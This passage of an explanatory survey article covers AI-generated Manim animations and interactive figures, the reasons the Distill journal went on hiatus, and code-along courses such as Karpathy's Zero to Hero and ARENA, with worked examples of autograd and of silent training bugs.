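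None of these tools helps an author decide what to show. Conlen says that Idyll offers no advice on where a control would help or how to make an article more memorable. Oderinwale proposes that authors share and embed each other's figures, as programmers do with code, but someone first has to make a good collection of them.

### Animations and figures written by AI

Language models can now write much of the code, and Manim is a popular choice because its programs control text, formulas and shapes exactly. A common failure is that the program doesn't run. *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (2026), which describes a system that makes videos of physics solutions, attributes this mainly to calls to Manim functions that don't exist and errors in LaTeX, the language used to typeset formulas. Manim also has two versions, Sanderson's own and one that volunteers maintain, and code for one often fails in the other.

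*ManiBench* (2026) lists 145 such incompatibilities and tests models on 12 animation problems. The best model, Kimi K2.5, produced a working video for only two thirds of the problems. Coverage of the elements needed to teach the idea averaged 0.18, so a program that runs may still leave out most of the explanation.

By November 2026, a much smaller model could almost always produce a video. Liang and Liao (2026), in *ManimCode*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to check and correct its own work:

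1. The model looks up the relevant Manim documentation and writes a program.
2. The computer runs the program. If it crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the code.
3. If the program produces a video, the model looks at sample frames and lists defects, such as overlapping labels or missing steps.
4. The model revises the program and repeats the process within a fixed limit, keeping the best version.

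On the researchers' own test, 96.6 percent of requests led to a video, up from 52.6 percent before training. The improvement was even larger for longer videos. When they added the model to two existing systems for making lectures, the number of completed videos rose from 19 to 107 out of 117 in one and from 53 to all 239 in the other.

Video quality improved far less, with the average score on the same test rising from 2.48 to 2.94. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote or revised the programs used as training examples and then reviewed its own work, so the same errors may affect both steps. The review used only eight frames per video, typically about one every two seconds, and could easily miss a mistake between frames.

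Programs written by people are not necessarily better. Liang and Liao collected about 21,000 Manim programs from public datasets, and roughly a third didn't run. Only 31 percent of those that ran met the quality standard, even after revision.

Interactive figures are harder to check than videos because they can behave differently for every user. In *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) had six models generate 2,497 explorable explanations of 127 computer science concepts. For each page, they extracted a graph of its possible states and the actions that connect them. A page about sorting, for instance, might have the states "unsorted", "comparing two numbers" and "sorted", with a button to advance. If the button jumped straight to "sorted", the graph would show that the user can't watch the algorithm work.

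The researchers scored each graph by its similarity to an ideal one and had people rate 166 of the pages. In a balanced sample, the graph scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the interactivity ratings, compared with 0.53 for a model's scores for how the pages looked. Standard software tests had a correlation of −0.60, so pages that did better on them tended to get worse ratings, perhaps because a page with few controls has little that can break. In a second, less balanced sample, the correlation for the graph scores fell to 0.21, too low to rule out chance.

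A language model can also review the figures, but *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), which retested Claude 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, reports that they did poorly at finding misleading elements in charts. The models in all these tests are older or smaller than the best ones available now, which probably fail less often.

AI has already made the programming much cheaper, but the content still needs checking. Suppose a model wrote a momentum figure with −βz instead of βz. The page would have the same sliders and states as a correct one, and at small step sizes the point would still move downhill, but raising β would slow it down. Only someone who already understood momentum would notice the mistake, and a student would conclude that momentum slows training.

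## Why Distill stopped publishing

Academics who spend months on an interactive article usually get less credit for it than for an ordinary paper, and Distill's founders set out to change that. They had been publishing articles informally since 2016 and officially launched Distill in March 2017. In their launch post, Carter and Olah wrote that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none devoted to this kind of work, so much of it didn't count as "real academic contributions."

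OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research supported Distill's launch. OpenAI announced that Karpathy would serve on the steering committee and that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was helping to fund a prize for clear explanations. Distill also joined the systems that index scholarly work. Nielsen expected this to help authors get academic credit, since their articles would appear in Google Scholar.

### Research debt

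Olah and Carter wanted to solve a problem they called research debt, which builds up when researchers publish results without making them understandable and leave that work to every reader. *Research Debt* compares a field to a mountain that grows with each new result, so the climb to the top gets harder unless someone builds stairs.

Researchers rarely build interactive explainers because the extra work mainly benefits readers. According to Distill, tens of thousands of people read each of its articles. If an author spent 100 extra hours on an explanation that saved 30,000 readers ten minutes each, the readers would save 5,000 hours in total. But the author would do all the extra work, and a hiring committee might count the result as only a blog post.

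### Early signs of trouble

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and attracted more than a million readers. In *Distill Update 2018*, the editors reported an average of 23 citations per paper, which would have put Distill in the top 2 percent of academic journals. They called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily select mostly influential work. Some articles came with notebooks that let readers rerun the experiments. More than 6,000 people opened one, or about 3 percent of those who viewed these articles.

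Few researchers have the design skills to make a good interactive article, so Distill's editors helped authors improve their drafts, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs. An editor with five free hours a week would have needed 4 to 16 weeks to help with one article. As a result, some authors went through what the editors called a "slow and indecisive review process."

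The update doesn't give the number of articles submitted to the journal or the average time to a decision. Its only submission figure is the 59 entries for the prize. Some of these were lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to judge them and still hadn't chosen a winner. Distill's submission page estimates one to four weeks for an initial decision and one to three months for peer review, but says the times vary a lot with how quickly authors respond.

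The editors then dropped their mentorship policy and began judging articles as submitted. This doesn't seem to have reduced the work enough, because three years later they described much the same problem.

### The argument for stopping

In July 2021, the editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. Olah and three colleagues drafted the statement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which explains why they no longer believed in the journal's founding idea.

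The founders had assumed that a journal's status would persuade institutions to take interactive articles seriously. In 2018, the editors still considered this legitimacy Distill's main contribution. By 2021, they had concluded that open-minded institutions value a good article wherever it appears, and that publication in Distill did little to persuade conservative ones.

They had also assumed that authors would produce more of this work if they had somewhere to publish it. The editors now thought the main obstacles were the effort each article takes and the rare mix of scientific and design skill it requires.

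The editors thought Distill had still been useful, but not because it was a journal. They listed its mentoring, its free page template, the articles by its own members, and the encouragement and community it gave authors, none of which requires accepting or rejecting papers.

Being a journal also limited what Distill could publish. Institutions wouldn't take it seriously unless it was the primary place of publication for its articles, so it could only consider work that differed substantially from anything its authors had formally published elsewhere. Someone who had already explained an idea in a conference paper couldn't just submit a better, interactive explanation of the same results.

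The editors recommended that most authors publish their work themselves. They argued that an informal review by colleagues is often faster and more helpful, because the author has a strong reason to organize it quickly and the reviewers want to help someone they know. When collaborators come from different institutions, a website made for a single article also keeps the work from seeming to belong to whichever institution hosts it. The researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already published articles this way with Distill's template.

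This advice best suits established researchers, who have colleagues to read their drafts and an audience that will find the published work. The editors acknowledge that journal review can give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, but suspect that it isn't a very effective way to provide that feedback.

### Conflicting roles and burnout

Mentoring put the editors in a difficult position because they might support an author for weeks and then have to reject the article. Their help also often came too late, after the author had already made the basic decisions about the article.

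Editors often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, which they compare to writing a short article of their own. Some authors offered to make them coauthors. This would have been a fair reward, but an editor can't independently judge an article they coauthored. Even if a colleague took over the decision, Distill would be publishing another article by an editor, and critics already thought it published too many of those.

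The editors defend writing some of Distill's articles themselves. They point out that few people make interactive explanations of machine learning, and several of those who do were running the journal. To avoid looking corrupt, they left several of their own pieces unpublished even though they thought readers would benefit from them.

Several volunteers burned out. The editors blame conflicting goals and unsustainable standards, and they admit they never settled how much help they owed people who submitted articles. By 2021 they were so exhausted that the fast, supportive review process they had planned had become much like an ordinary journal's.

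They considered handing Distill over to someone else but decided that much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" they wanted to preserve. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage other people from starting something better, and would give anyone planning a similar journal the wrong idea of what volunteers can sustain. Anyone can still use the template, but a new team would have to start without Distill's name and readership.

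### How well the account holds up

The statement is the editors' own testimony and contains no data on how institutions treated Distill articles. We don't know, for example, how many authors found that an article helped them get a job or promotion. Their description of the workload is better supported, because they had described the same problem in 2018, when they still intended to expand the journal.

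The harshest outside criticism also dates from 2018, when the publishing executive Kent Anderson wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* that he suspected Distill was a house journal Google didn't want to acknowledge. The founders had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson found no record of a separate legal entity, noted that Google owned the web address, and got no reply from the editors. He counted 21 Google employees among 26 authors and reported that 12 of the 26 had been editors.

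The claim that editors made up nearly half of Distill's authors is wrong, because the 12 "authors" are only three people. Anderson added up six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after publishing it.

Counting articles instead of authors makes the criticism stronger. In the list on Distill's home page, Olah or Carter wrote or cowrote seven of the ten articles that had appeared by then and six of the 20 entries since, excluding editorial notices. The founders' share fell from 70 to 30 percent, although the later figure would be higher if it included other editors or counted each article in the Circuits thread separately.

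Distill did take precautions. Editors could not handle their own submissions, so they chose an outside researcher as acting editor for these. Reviews of published articles were public. The blogger Stephen Downes replied to Anderson that people already took Distill seriously, and described the Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies.

The hiatus statement leaves out the possible effect of Google's large role. Industry lab employees may be able to spend 100 hours on an article without needing a university to reward it. If they wrote most of the early articles, Distill was a poor test of whether a journal could change what academics do.

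In a 2025 analysis on the Topos Institute's blog, Oderinwale also thinks academic incentives still matter. Academics are often too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, so projects like Distill will mainly attract people outside universities until that changes. This is compatible with the editors' experience, since lack of credit may well hold authors back even if a small new journal can't provide that credit.

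Oderinwale agrees with the editors that Distill closed largely because of burnout, but adds that the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. The essay presents no new evidence from inside the journal, so it adds little support for the burnout explanation.

Neither the hiatus statement nor the 2018 update discusses paying editors. Anderson had suggested adding a management layer, and the Alignment Journal, a new journal for AI alignment research, is trying something similar. It began inviting selected papers in 2026 and has grants for its first year, two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations. Such a staff could have relieved Distill's editors of administration. The 50 hours of editing and design would have been harder to hand over, because that work requires the rare mix of skills that authors lack.

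### What replaced Distill

Distill published two more articles after the announcement, both about graph neural networks, which process data made up of connected items. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the journal's overview page, now describes Distill as having "operated 2016-2021" and being on indefinite hiatus. Its articles are still online. If Distill's existence had been discouraging competitors, one might have expected a replacement within a few years. Oderinwale still saw none in 2025, which suggests that the effort involved was the bigger obstacle.

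The Circuits research continued on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists more than 50 items between December 2021 and July 2026. A few are for learners, including exercises and informal talks from 2021 and a 2025 note on getting started in interpretability.

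Most of the rest are for specialists. For example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a sparse autoencoder that works on the average of all the token vectors in one turn of a conversation, so that researchers have fewer features to examine. According to the introduction to the update, readers should treat such results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Someone who has just learned what a residual stream is would struggle to follow them. The site also belongs to one company, so it can't be a neutral venue for authors from elsewhere.

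The blog-post track at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, is open to everyone and is meant to take less work than a Distill article. In their call for 2026, the organizers mention Distill's standard of "100+ hours" as something to avoid and ask for ideas and clear writing instead of dynamic visualizations. In the previous round, reviewers judged posts partly on how clearly they taught, without knowing who wrote them.

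Soon after Distill's launch, Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) similarly suggested that anyone with half-decent notes on a poorly explained topic can reduce research debt a little by polishing them and putting them online.

The track's fifth round, in 2026, had 58 posters, according to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). That is nearly twice as many contributions as Distill's home page lists in total, which fits the view that effort was the bottleneck. But a poster at a major conference also brings recognition, so the numbers don't show whether lower effort or recognition attracted authors. The conference accepted 5,357 ordinary papers the same year, and the organizers still say that few researchers keep up a blog because posts earn less recognition than papers.

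VISxAI, a workshop that Distill's editors recommended in 2021, comes closest to the journal's explorable explanations. Its ninth edition was on the 2026 program of IEEE VIS, a visualization conference in Boston. Authors submit "explainables," interactive visual explanations of machine learning topics from clustering methods to algorithmic bias. The organizers say these have become educational resources outside academia too. Hohman, who cowrote Distill's 2020 review of interactive articles, is one of the organizers.

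Newer journals have other purposes. *New open access journal on visualization and interaction* (2023) describes the launch of JoVI, which has an experimental track for interactive formats but isn't about machine learning. The Alignment Journal accepts articles that bring existing research together, but only if each is the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. It also normally rejects reports of findings from inside a model unless they make a formal claim about what such findings can establish, so it would probably reject much of the Circuits work.

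So beginners have no full replacement for Distill, although it was only partly for them. Oderinwale thinks it mainly served technical researchers, especially in interpretability. Its articles on momentum, t-SNE and image networks are still useful to students. But Distill never published an introduction to transformer language models, so students need the videos and browser tools to learn about those models.

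## Courses in which students code a network themselves

In a code-along course, students write and run a network's code themselves, following a teacher or a set of exercises. This takes much longer than watching a video or using a browser tool, but students run into mistakes they wouldn't see in a demonstration of a network that already works.

### What students build

Karpathy's *Zero to Hero* is a series of eight video lectures, about 14.5 hours in total.

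| Lecture | Length | What students write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 25 min | An engine that computes derivatives, and a tiny network |
| 2 | 1 h 57 min | A model that predicts each letter from the one before it |
| 3 | 1 h 15 min | An MLP that predicts the next letter |
| 4 | 1 h 55 min | Tools for diagnosing a network that trains badly |
| 5 | 1 h 55 min | Backpropagation through the MLP by hand |
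| 6 | 56 min | A deeper network with a tree-like structure |
| 7 | 1 h 56 min | A small GPT |
| 8 | 2 h 13 min | The tokenizer used in the GPT series |

The syllabus ends with "ongoing...", but the next lecture may be delayed. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined the company's pretraining team in May. In a statement quoted by Daring Fireball (2026), he says he plans to resume his work on education "in time."

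Students can also read a complete, much shorter program. In *microgpt*, Karpathy (2026) explains 200 lines of Python that train a small GPT without outside libraries. The model trains on about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "karai". Its 27 tokens are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start or end of a name. Training takes about a minute on his laptop.

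The model has 4,192 parameters, few enough to count by hand. Each vector has 16 numbers, so the embedding table and the output matrix have 27 × 16 = 432 parameters each, and the position vectors have 256 altogether. The four attention matrices have 1,024 in total, and the two MLP matrices have 2,048.

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) adds the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Willison put the first version at about 8,000 lines, so most students will run and modify it rather than write it. By March 2026, it could train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks in two hours on eight rented graphics processors (GPUs), for about $48. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019. The largest speedup since January came from switching datasets, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

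When Willison asked a nanochat model about dogs, its reply was in the voice of a vet who had worked with over 1,000 dogs. The model had learned the style of a friendly answer, but the vet's biography was made up.

The GPT-2 exercise that Nanda and Smith recommend is more demanding than following a video because students fill in the missing code themselves. Nanda and Smith explain that machine learning engineers can often treat a transformer as a black box, but interpretability researchers need to know all its parts and how they fit together.

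ARENA's exercises continue from there into safety research. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists five chapters as of August 2026. In the first chapter's six exercise sets, students build convolutional networks and their own automatic differentiation system, among other things. The second chapter has 12 sets and begins with students writing a transformer from scratch. They then study trained models by looking for induction heads and working with linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

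In February 2026, *New ARENA material* added eight exercise sets on interpretability and alignment science. It recommends building the transformer before attempting any of them.

Two video courses came out in October 2026. *Build and Train a 25M Parameter LLM From Scratch on Your CPU* (Carnes, 2026) presents one in which students pretrain and fine-tune a 25-million-parameter model on an ordinary laptop. *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) offers more than 11 hours of coding on evaluation, reinforcement learning and other ways to improve a pretrained model. The second is a good choice for students who know the 3Blue1Brown series, which barely covers reinforcement learning.

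### How an autograd engine works

*micrograd*, the engine in Karpathy's first lecture, automates the chain-rule calculation from the digit lessons. Programmers call this automatic differentiation, or autograd. The engine takes only about 100 lines of code because it handles single numbers and splits every neuron into additions and multiplications.

Each number in the program is a small record, or node. It holds a value, a gradient that starts at zero, and a list of the inputs that produced it. For each input, the node also stores the derivative of the result with respect to that input, called the local derivative. In pseudocode:

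```
multiply(a, b):
    new node with value a.value * b.value
    inputs: a, b
    local derivatives: b.value, a.value

add(a, b):
    new node with value a.value + b.value
    inputs: a, b
    local derivatives: 1, 1

backward(loss):
    loss.grad = 1
    for each node, from the loss back to the start:
        for each input and its local derivative d:
            input.grad += d * node.grad
```

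Karpathy's example is L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Going forward, the program creates two new nodes:

| Node | Value | Local derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| c = a × b | 6 | 3 for a, 2 for b |
| L = c + a | 8 | 1 for c, 1 for a |

The engine then works backwards:

1. It sets the gradient of L to 1.
2. From L, it adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the gradient of c and 1 × 1 = 1 to the gradient of a.
3. From c, it adds 3 × 1 = 3 to the gradient of a, which is now 4, and 2 × 1 = 2 to the gradient of b.

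As a check, raising a to 2.001 raises L to 8.004, an increase 4 times as large.

The "+=" is needed because a affects L in two ways. If the student typed "=" instead, the 3 would overwrite the 1, leaving a with a gradient of 3. The gradient of b would still be correct, so a test that checked only b's gradient would pass despite the mistake.

The engine must also process everything computed from a node before it processes the node itself. Otherwise, it would pass on a gradient that is missing some of its contributions.

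PyTorch uses the same algorithm but records operations on arrays, which makes it far faster. A student who has written the small version knows what PyTorch does when a program calls its backward function, and why the program has to clear the gradients afterwards.

### Mistakes that don't stop the program

Some mistakes crash the program, so the student at least knows something is wrong, but others let training continue and produce plausible numbers. A video normally shows working code, so viewers rarely see these errors or learn how to detect them.

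One quick check is to look at the loss before training. An untrained model has no reason to prefer any token, so it should give all of them about the same probability. With 27 tokens, the loss should be close to

−ln(1/27) = ln 27 = 3.30

For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the loss before training should be about 10.8. In Karpathy's program, the loss on the first name used in training is 3.37, slightly above the 3.30 expected if all options were equally likely, because the random starting weights make some letters a little more likely than others. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely letters.

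A much higher starting loss means that the model gives high probability to the wrong letters, probably because the starting weights are too large. For example, if one letter has a score of 5 and the other 26 have a score of 0, the loss is 5.16 whenever one of those 26 comes next.

A lower starting loss is also suspicious, because an untrained model has learned nothing about names. If a student processes eight positions at once and accidentally applies softmax across the positions instead of the letters, each probability is about 1/8 and the loss starts at ln 8 = 2.08.

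Checking the initial loss won't reveal a missing attention mask, however. Without the mask, the model has access to the next letter, but its random weights can't yet use it, so the loss still starts near 3.30. During training, the model learns to copy that letter, and the loss falls far lower than it should. The student may mistake this for success until the model has to generate a name and has no next letter to copy.

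A better test for the mask is to change the last letter of the input and run the model again. The outputs at all earlier positions should not change. In microgpt, earlier positions can't use later letters, because the model processes one letter at a time and hasn't computed the later keys yet. A student who has only worked with microgpt will have to learn about the mask elsewhere.

Arrays with the wrong shape are another common problem. Nanda and Smith warn that beginners get into trouble with PyTorch mainly when multiplying and rearranging arrays. If two arrays have different but compatible shapes, PyTorch silently stretches them to fit, which is called broadcasting.

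For example, suppose a model's predictions and their targets are both 1, 2 and 3, so the loss should be zero. If the predictions are stored as a column and the targets as a row, subtracting them gives a 3 × 3 grid that compares every prediction with every target. The average squared error is then 12/9 = 1.33. Training would lower it to 0.67 by making all three predictions 2, the average of the targets. The loss would go down, as in a successful run, but the model would have learned to ignore its input.

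Students can make a similar mistake with attention. The grid of scores has as many rows as columns, so softmax runs without an error in either direction. 3Blue1Brown draws one column per query, while most code uses one row per query, and a student who copies the picture could easily choose the wrong direction. Each token's attention weights should add up to 1, but with four tokens, equal scores and a mask, the first token's would add up to 0.25 and the last token's to 2.08.

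To prevent such errors, Nanda and Smith strongly recommend einops and the multiplication function einsum, both of which let programmers label an array's dimensions. Printing a few sums also helps.

Forgetting to reset the gradients is harder to notice, because "+=" then adds each new gradient to all the old ones. This is the momentum method with β = 1, so the model never forgets a past slope. Suppose the loss is w², the learning rate is 0.1 and w starts at 1:

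| Step | w with reset | w without reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.81 |
| 6 | 0.26 | −1.00 |

For the first three steps, the faulty program looks better than the correct one. It then overshoots, and w keeps swinging between about 1 and −1.

### How much time it takes

The videos in *Zero to Hero* run 14.5 hours, but students who type the code, fix their errors and try the exercises will need considerably longer.

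*ARENA learning experience* reports that one learner spent 42.7 hours on an older version of ARENA, including 2 on backpropagation, 3 on the transformer and 5 on interpretability. The learner skipped three parts of the backpropagation exercise and some of the interpretability exercises, so these times are a poor guide for anyone who wants to do every exercise.

ARENA's in-person participants spend two full weeks on the first two chapters. In Scriven's *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), some participants said that they and others got only about halfway through the material in the second week. ARENA doesn't expect people who study alone to keep that pace, and it has a Slack group where they can find study partners.

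Students may find it harder to finish a curriculum alone than to understand the material. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time course that uses ARENA's curriculum and meets on Saturdays. Participants studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week outside the sessions. On average, they estimated their chance of completing the curriculum without the course at 41.8 percent, and 9 of 19 estimated it at 30 percent or lower. One ARENA participant said the main benefit was the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen," rather than faster learning.

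### What ARENA's participants gained

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills from 1 to 10 before and after the program. The table shows the average ratings for the two 2026 groups with published results, 29 people in the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* and 26 in the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*.

| Self-rated skill | January–February | May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
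| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Mechanistic interpretability overall | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning overall | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |

The second group also rated their confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch. They arrived fairly confident, at 6.6, and finished at 9.2, with 16 of the 26 giving themselves a 10. One participant said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like having "learned months of work in just a few hours." The group's final rating for interpretability was much lower, which suggests that writing a transformer is only a first step in learning to study one.

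Ratings like these can mislead because people's standards change as they learn. ARENA therefore asked participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. In the first group, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged their skills. In the second, most thought their ratings had been about right, while a significant minority thought they had been too low and two thought they had been too high. These answers make it less likely that the gains are an illusion, but they are also self-assessments.

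The second group estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. This covers the four weeks of teaching in the five-week program but not the final projects, so participants believed they had learned about 2.4 times as fast. These estimates are rough. For the transformer week, they averaged 2.4 weeks, down from 3.2 in the previous group.

At the end of the program, six of the 26 ARENA participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before it began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA.

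None of this evidence shows whether students learn more by coding a network than by using a visual explainer. ARENA had no control group, and its participants also got lectures, teaching assistants and programming partners. The Transformer Explainer trial had comparison groups, but none of them wrote code. ARENA had 571 applicants for about 30 places, so its organizers could learn more by giving the same practical test to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

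### When an AI assistant can do the exercises

Even *Zero to Hero* uses some AI help, since GitHub Copilot suggests code in the lecture on building a GPT. Today's assistants can do far more. In October 2025, Karpathy said coding agents had been unhelpful for nanochat, partly because they kept treating its code as more conventional than it was. According to Willison, by February 2026 Karpathy thought the agents had basically started to work in December 2025. In *HackerTube*, Karpathy (2026) wrote in October that he no longer reads or writes code and has Claude do everything.

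Course exercises were probably among the first things agents could do well. Karpathy noted in 2025 that agents were good at code that appears often on the internet, and many versions of GPT-2 are public. An agent can also run an exercise's automatic checks and keep revising until they pass. A passing notebook therefore no longer shows that the student understands a transformer, unless the student also followed the rule against copying.

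Even without AI, a student can copy all the code from a video and end up with a working model they can't explain. Predicting the effect of a change is a better test of understanding than getting the code to run. For instance, if a student replaces the names in microgpt's training data with lowercase phrases containing spaces, the vocabulary has 28 tokens, so the loss should start near ln 28 = 3.33.

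A student can still usefully ask an assistant to explain an error message or give a hint. The contribution rules for *nanochat* sensibly require contributors to disclose parts with substantial AI input that they didn't write themselves or don't fully understand. A student could likewise mark such parts in a notebook and return to them later.

Professionals also need to work with coding agents, and agentic coding was among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add. But an agent can leave out a mask or mix up two dimensions, and the program may still run. Someone who has made these mistakes by hand is more likely to know what to check. Writing a transformer is now more useful as practice for reviewing an agent's code than as a way to get a transformer.

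### Watching first or building first

Watching is enough for some students, such as those who use *Week 0* to prepare for the MIT reading group, because they won't have to debug a transformer.

Nanda and Smith argue that future researchers should start coding early, because dealing with unexpected practical problems is the best way to learn. Raschka also says that, in his experience, building a model from scratch is the best way to understand it. All of them are experienced teachers of this approach, but none compares their students with students who learned differently.

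The argument for watching before coding is that beginners who don't know what a query is for can't debug attention, and may spend hours on array shapes while learning little about the model. Even ARENA's well-prepared participants often wanted more explanation. About ten of the 26 criticized the morning lectures, most commonly for being rushed, though a similar number praised them. Some suggested reading the material before class.

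Alternating seems best for most people who plan to do technical work. A two-hour playlist gives them an overview at little cost, but if they watch all of it before writing anything, they may not notice what they have misunderstood. They could instead stop after each of these topics in the 3Blue1Brown series and build a small piece:

| Topic | What to build | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | An autograd engine | For a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, the gradients are 4 and 2 |
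| Text prediction | A model that predicts each letter from the one before it | With 27 tokens, the loss starts near 3.30 |
| Attention | One head with a mask | Changing the last token leaves earlier outputs unchanged |
| MLP layers | A complete small transformer | With microgpt's settings, it has 4,192 parameters |

Each piece of code should be short enough for the student to write again from an empty file the next day. A student who gets stuck can rewatch the part of the lesson that covers that step.
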